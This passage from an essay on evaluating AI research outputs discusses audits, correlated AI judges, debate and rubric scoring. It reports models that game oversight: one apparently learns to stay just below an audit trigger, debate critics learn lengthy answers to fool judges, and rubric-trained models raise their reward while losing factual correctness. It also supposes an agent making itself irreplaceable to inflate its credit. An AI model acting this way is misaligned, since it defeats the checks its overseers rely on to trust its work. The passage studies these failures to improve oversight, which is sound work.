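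Other results are more favorable to random audits. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, reduced cheating in a very small model by checking a random quarter of accepted answers, though they used a different correction. Wang and colleagues found random audits as effective, per audit, as targeting answers on which two reward models disagreed. They also saw a slight, statistically uncertain sign that the model was learning to stay just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit. A sensible developer would probably target most audits but keep some random, because only random audits give an unbiased estimate of how much gaming there is.

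The auditor may also change its behaviour if the developer trains it. In a model by Agarwal and colleagues, heavier penalties make wrong answers rarer, so auditing brings fewer rewards and the auditor audits less. They kept adjusting both sides' rewards during training and report up to 52 percent fewer confidently wrong answers on programming problems.

All these experiments had an auditor that was reliable, or at least much better than the evaluator used in training, and such an auditor is hard to arrange for research. The figure of 390 also assumes that every trick has an even chance of being caught. If audits always catch half the tricks and never catch the rest, no penalty will deter the undetected ones, and training will shift the model towards them. Li and colleagues give the same warning about auditors with blind spots. Auditors of research could expose invented results by rerunning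 the experiments and inspecting the code, but they couldn't tell whether an honest result will matter in ten years.

### Several independent judges

A single grant reviewer is unreliable and a dozen are much better, but a dozen AI judges help as much only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

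$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In Kohli's main test it was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 percent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a similar figure, 3.5 independent votes from ten judges. Choosing models from different families, or changing the style of the prompts, did not remove the shared errors.

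Instead of adding votes, evaluators can use debate, in which one model defends an answer, another attacks it and a judge decides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed 45 percent of the gap.

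The critic soon learned to write at great length, which won it almost every debate until Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to 150 words. They think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it.

Whether debate helps also depends on the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about obscure science and technology, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while talking to a single adviser did not help. Panels of people with weighted votes did better still, rising from 46 to 65 percent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be chance. No kind of panel significantly helped the AI judges.

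*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, on code and logic tasks, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, so developers may not need long exchanges.

These are real tests, but every question had a known answer. When a critic points to a wrong step in a proof, the judge can check it. But if two models argue about which of two research programmes will matter more in 2036, the judge has nothing to check and may reward the more persuasive model. For such questions, I expect a few human specialists who disagree with one another to do better than a large panel of similar models.

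### Separate scores for correctness, usefulness and credit

The Clay Mathematics Institute now has to decide what to do about a correct proof that nobody understands, partly because its rules used one prize to reward both correctness and insight. *AutoResearch AI* proposes scoring automated research separately on novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance (a record of where each claim came from).

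The best evidence for scoring qualities separately comes from a training run that used a single score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using a fairly accurate AI grader and a rubric for each question. Three leading AI models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

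In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, about 90 percent of the weight went to including something in the answer, and under 9 percent went to avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong. A developer can at least watch for the problem by grading a sample of answers twice, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does every 20 training steps, with the judge used in training and with a stronger judge from another model family.

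Separate scores reveal when an answer sacrifices correctness for completeness, but they don't prevent it, because training needs a single number and the result depends on how the developer combines the scores. If one answer scores 9 for completeness and 2 for correctness, and another scores 5 for both, adding the scores favours the first by 11 to 10, while multiplying them favours the second by 25 to 18. Multiplying makes it harder to make up for a serious fault with strength elsewhere. But if an evaluator wrongly gives a correct result zero, the total is also zero, whatever else the work achieved. Mahmoud and colleagues have shown what a single score can hide, but they did not train a model on separate ones.

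AI evaluation could differ most from human practice in how it assigns credit. Shapley's rule gave the analyst in the earlier example too small a share to make useful work worth doing, because a sponsor can't pay out more than the money available. A training run has no fixed budget of points, so a developer could give each agent credit for its full counterfactual impact, even if the total exceeded the value of the whole project.

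This idea is an untested argument from economics. Its obvious weakness is that an agent can raise its counterfactual impact by making itself hard to replace, for example by writing code that no other agent can follow. If the developer then reran the project without that agent, the team would fail, and the agent would get credit for the whole result.
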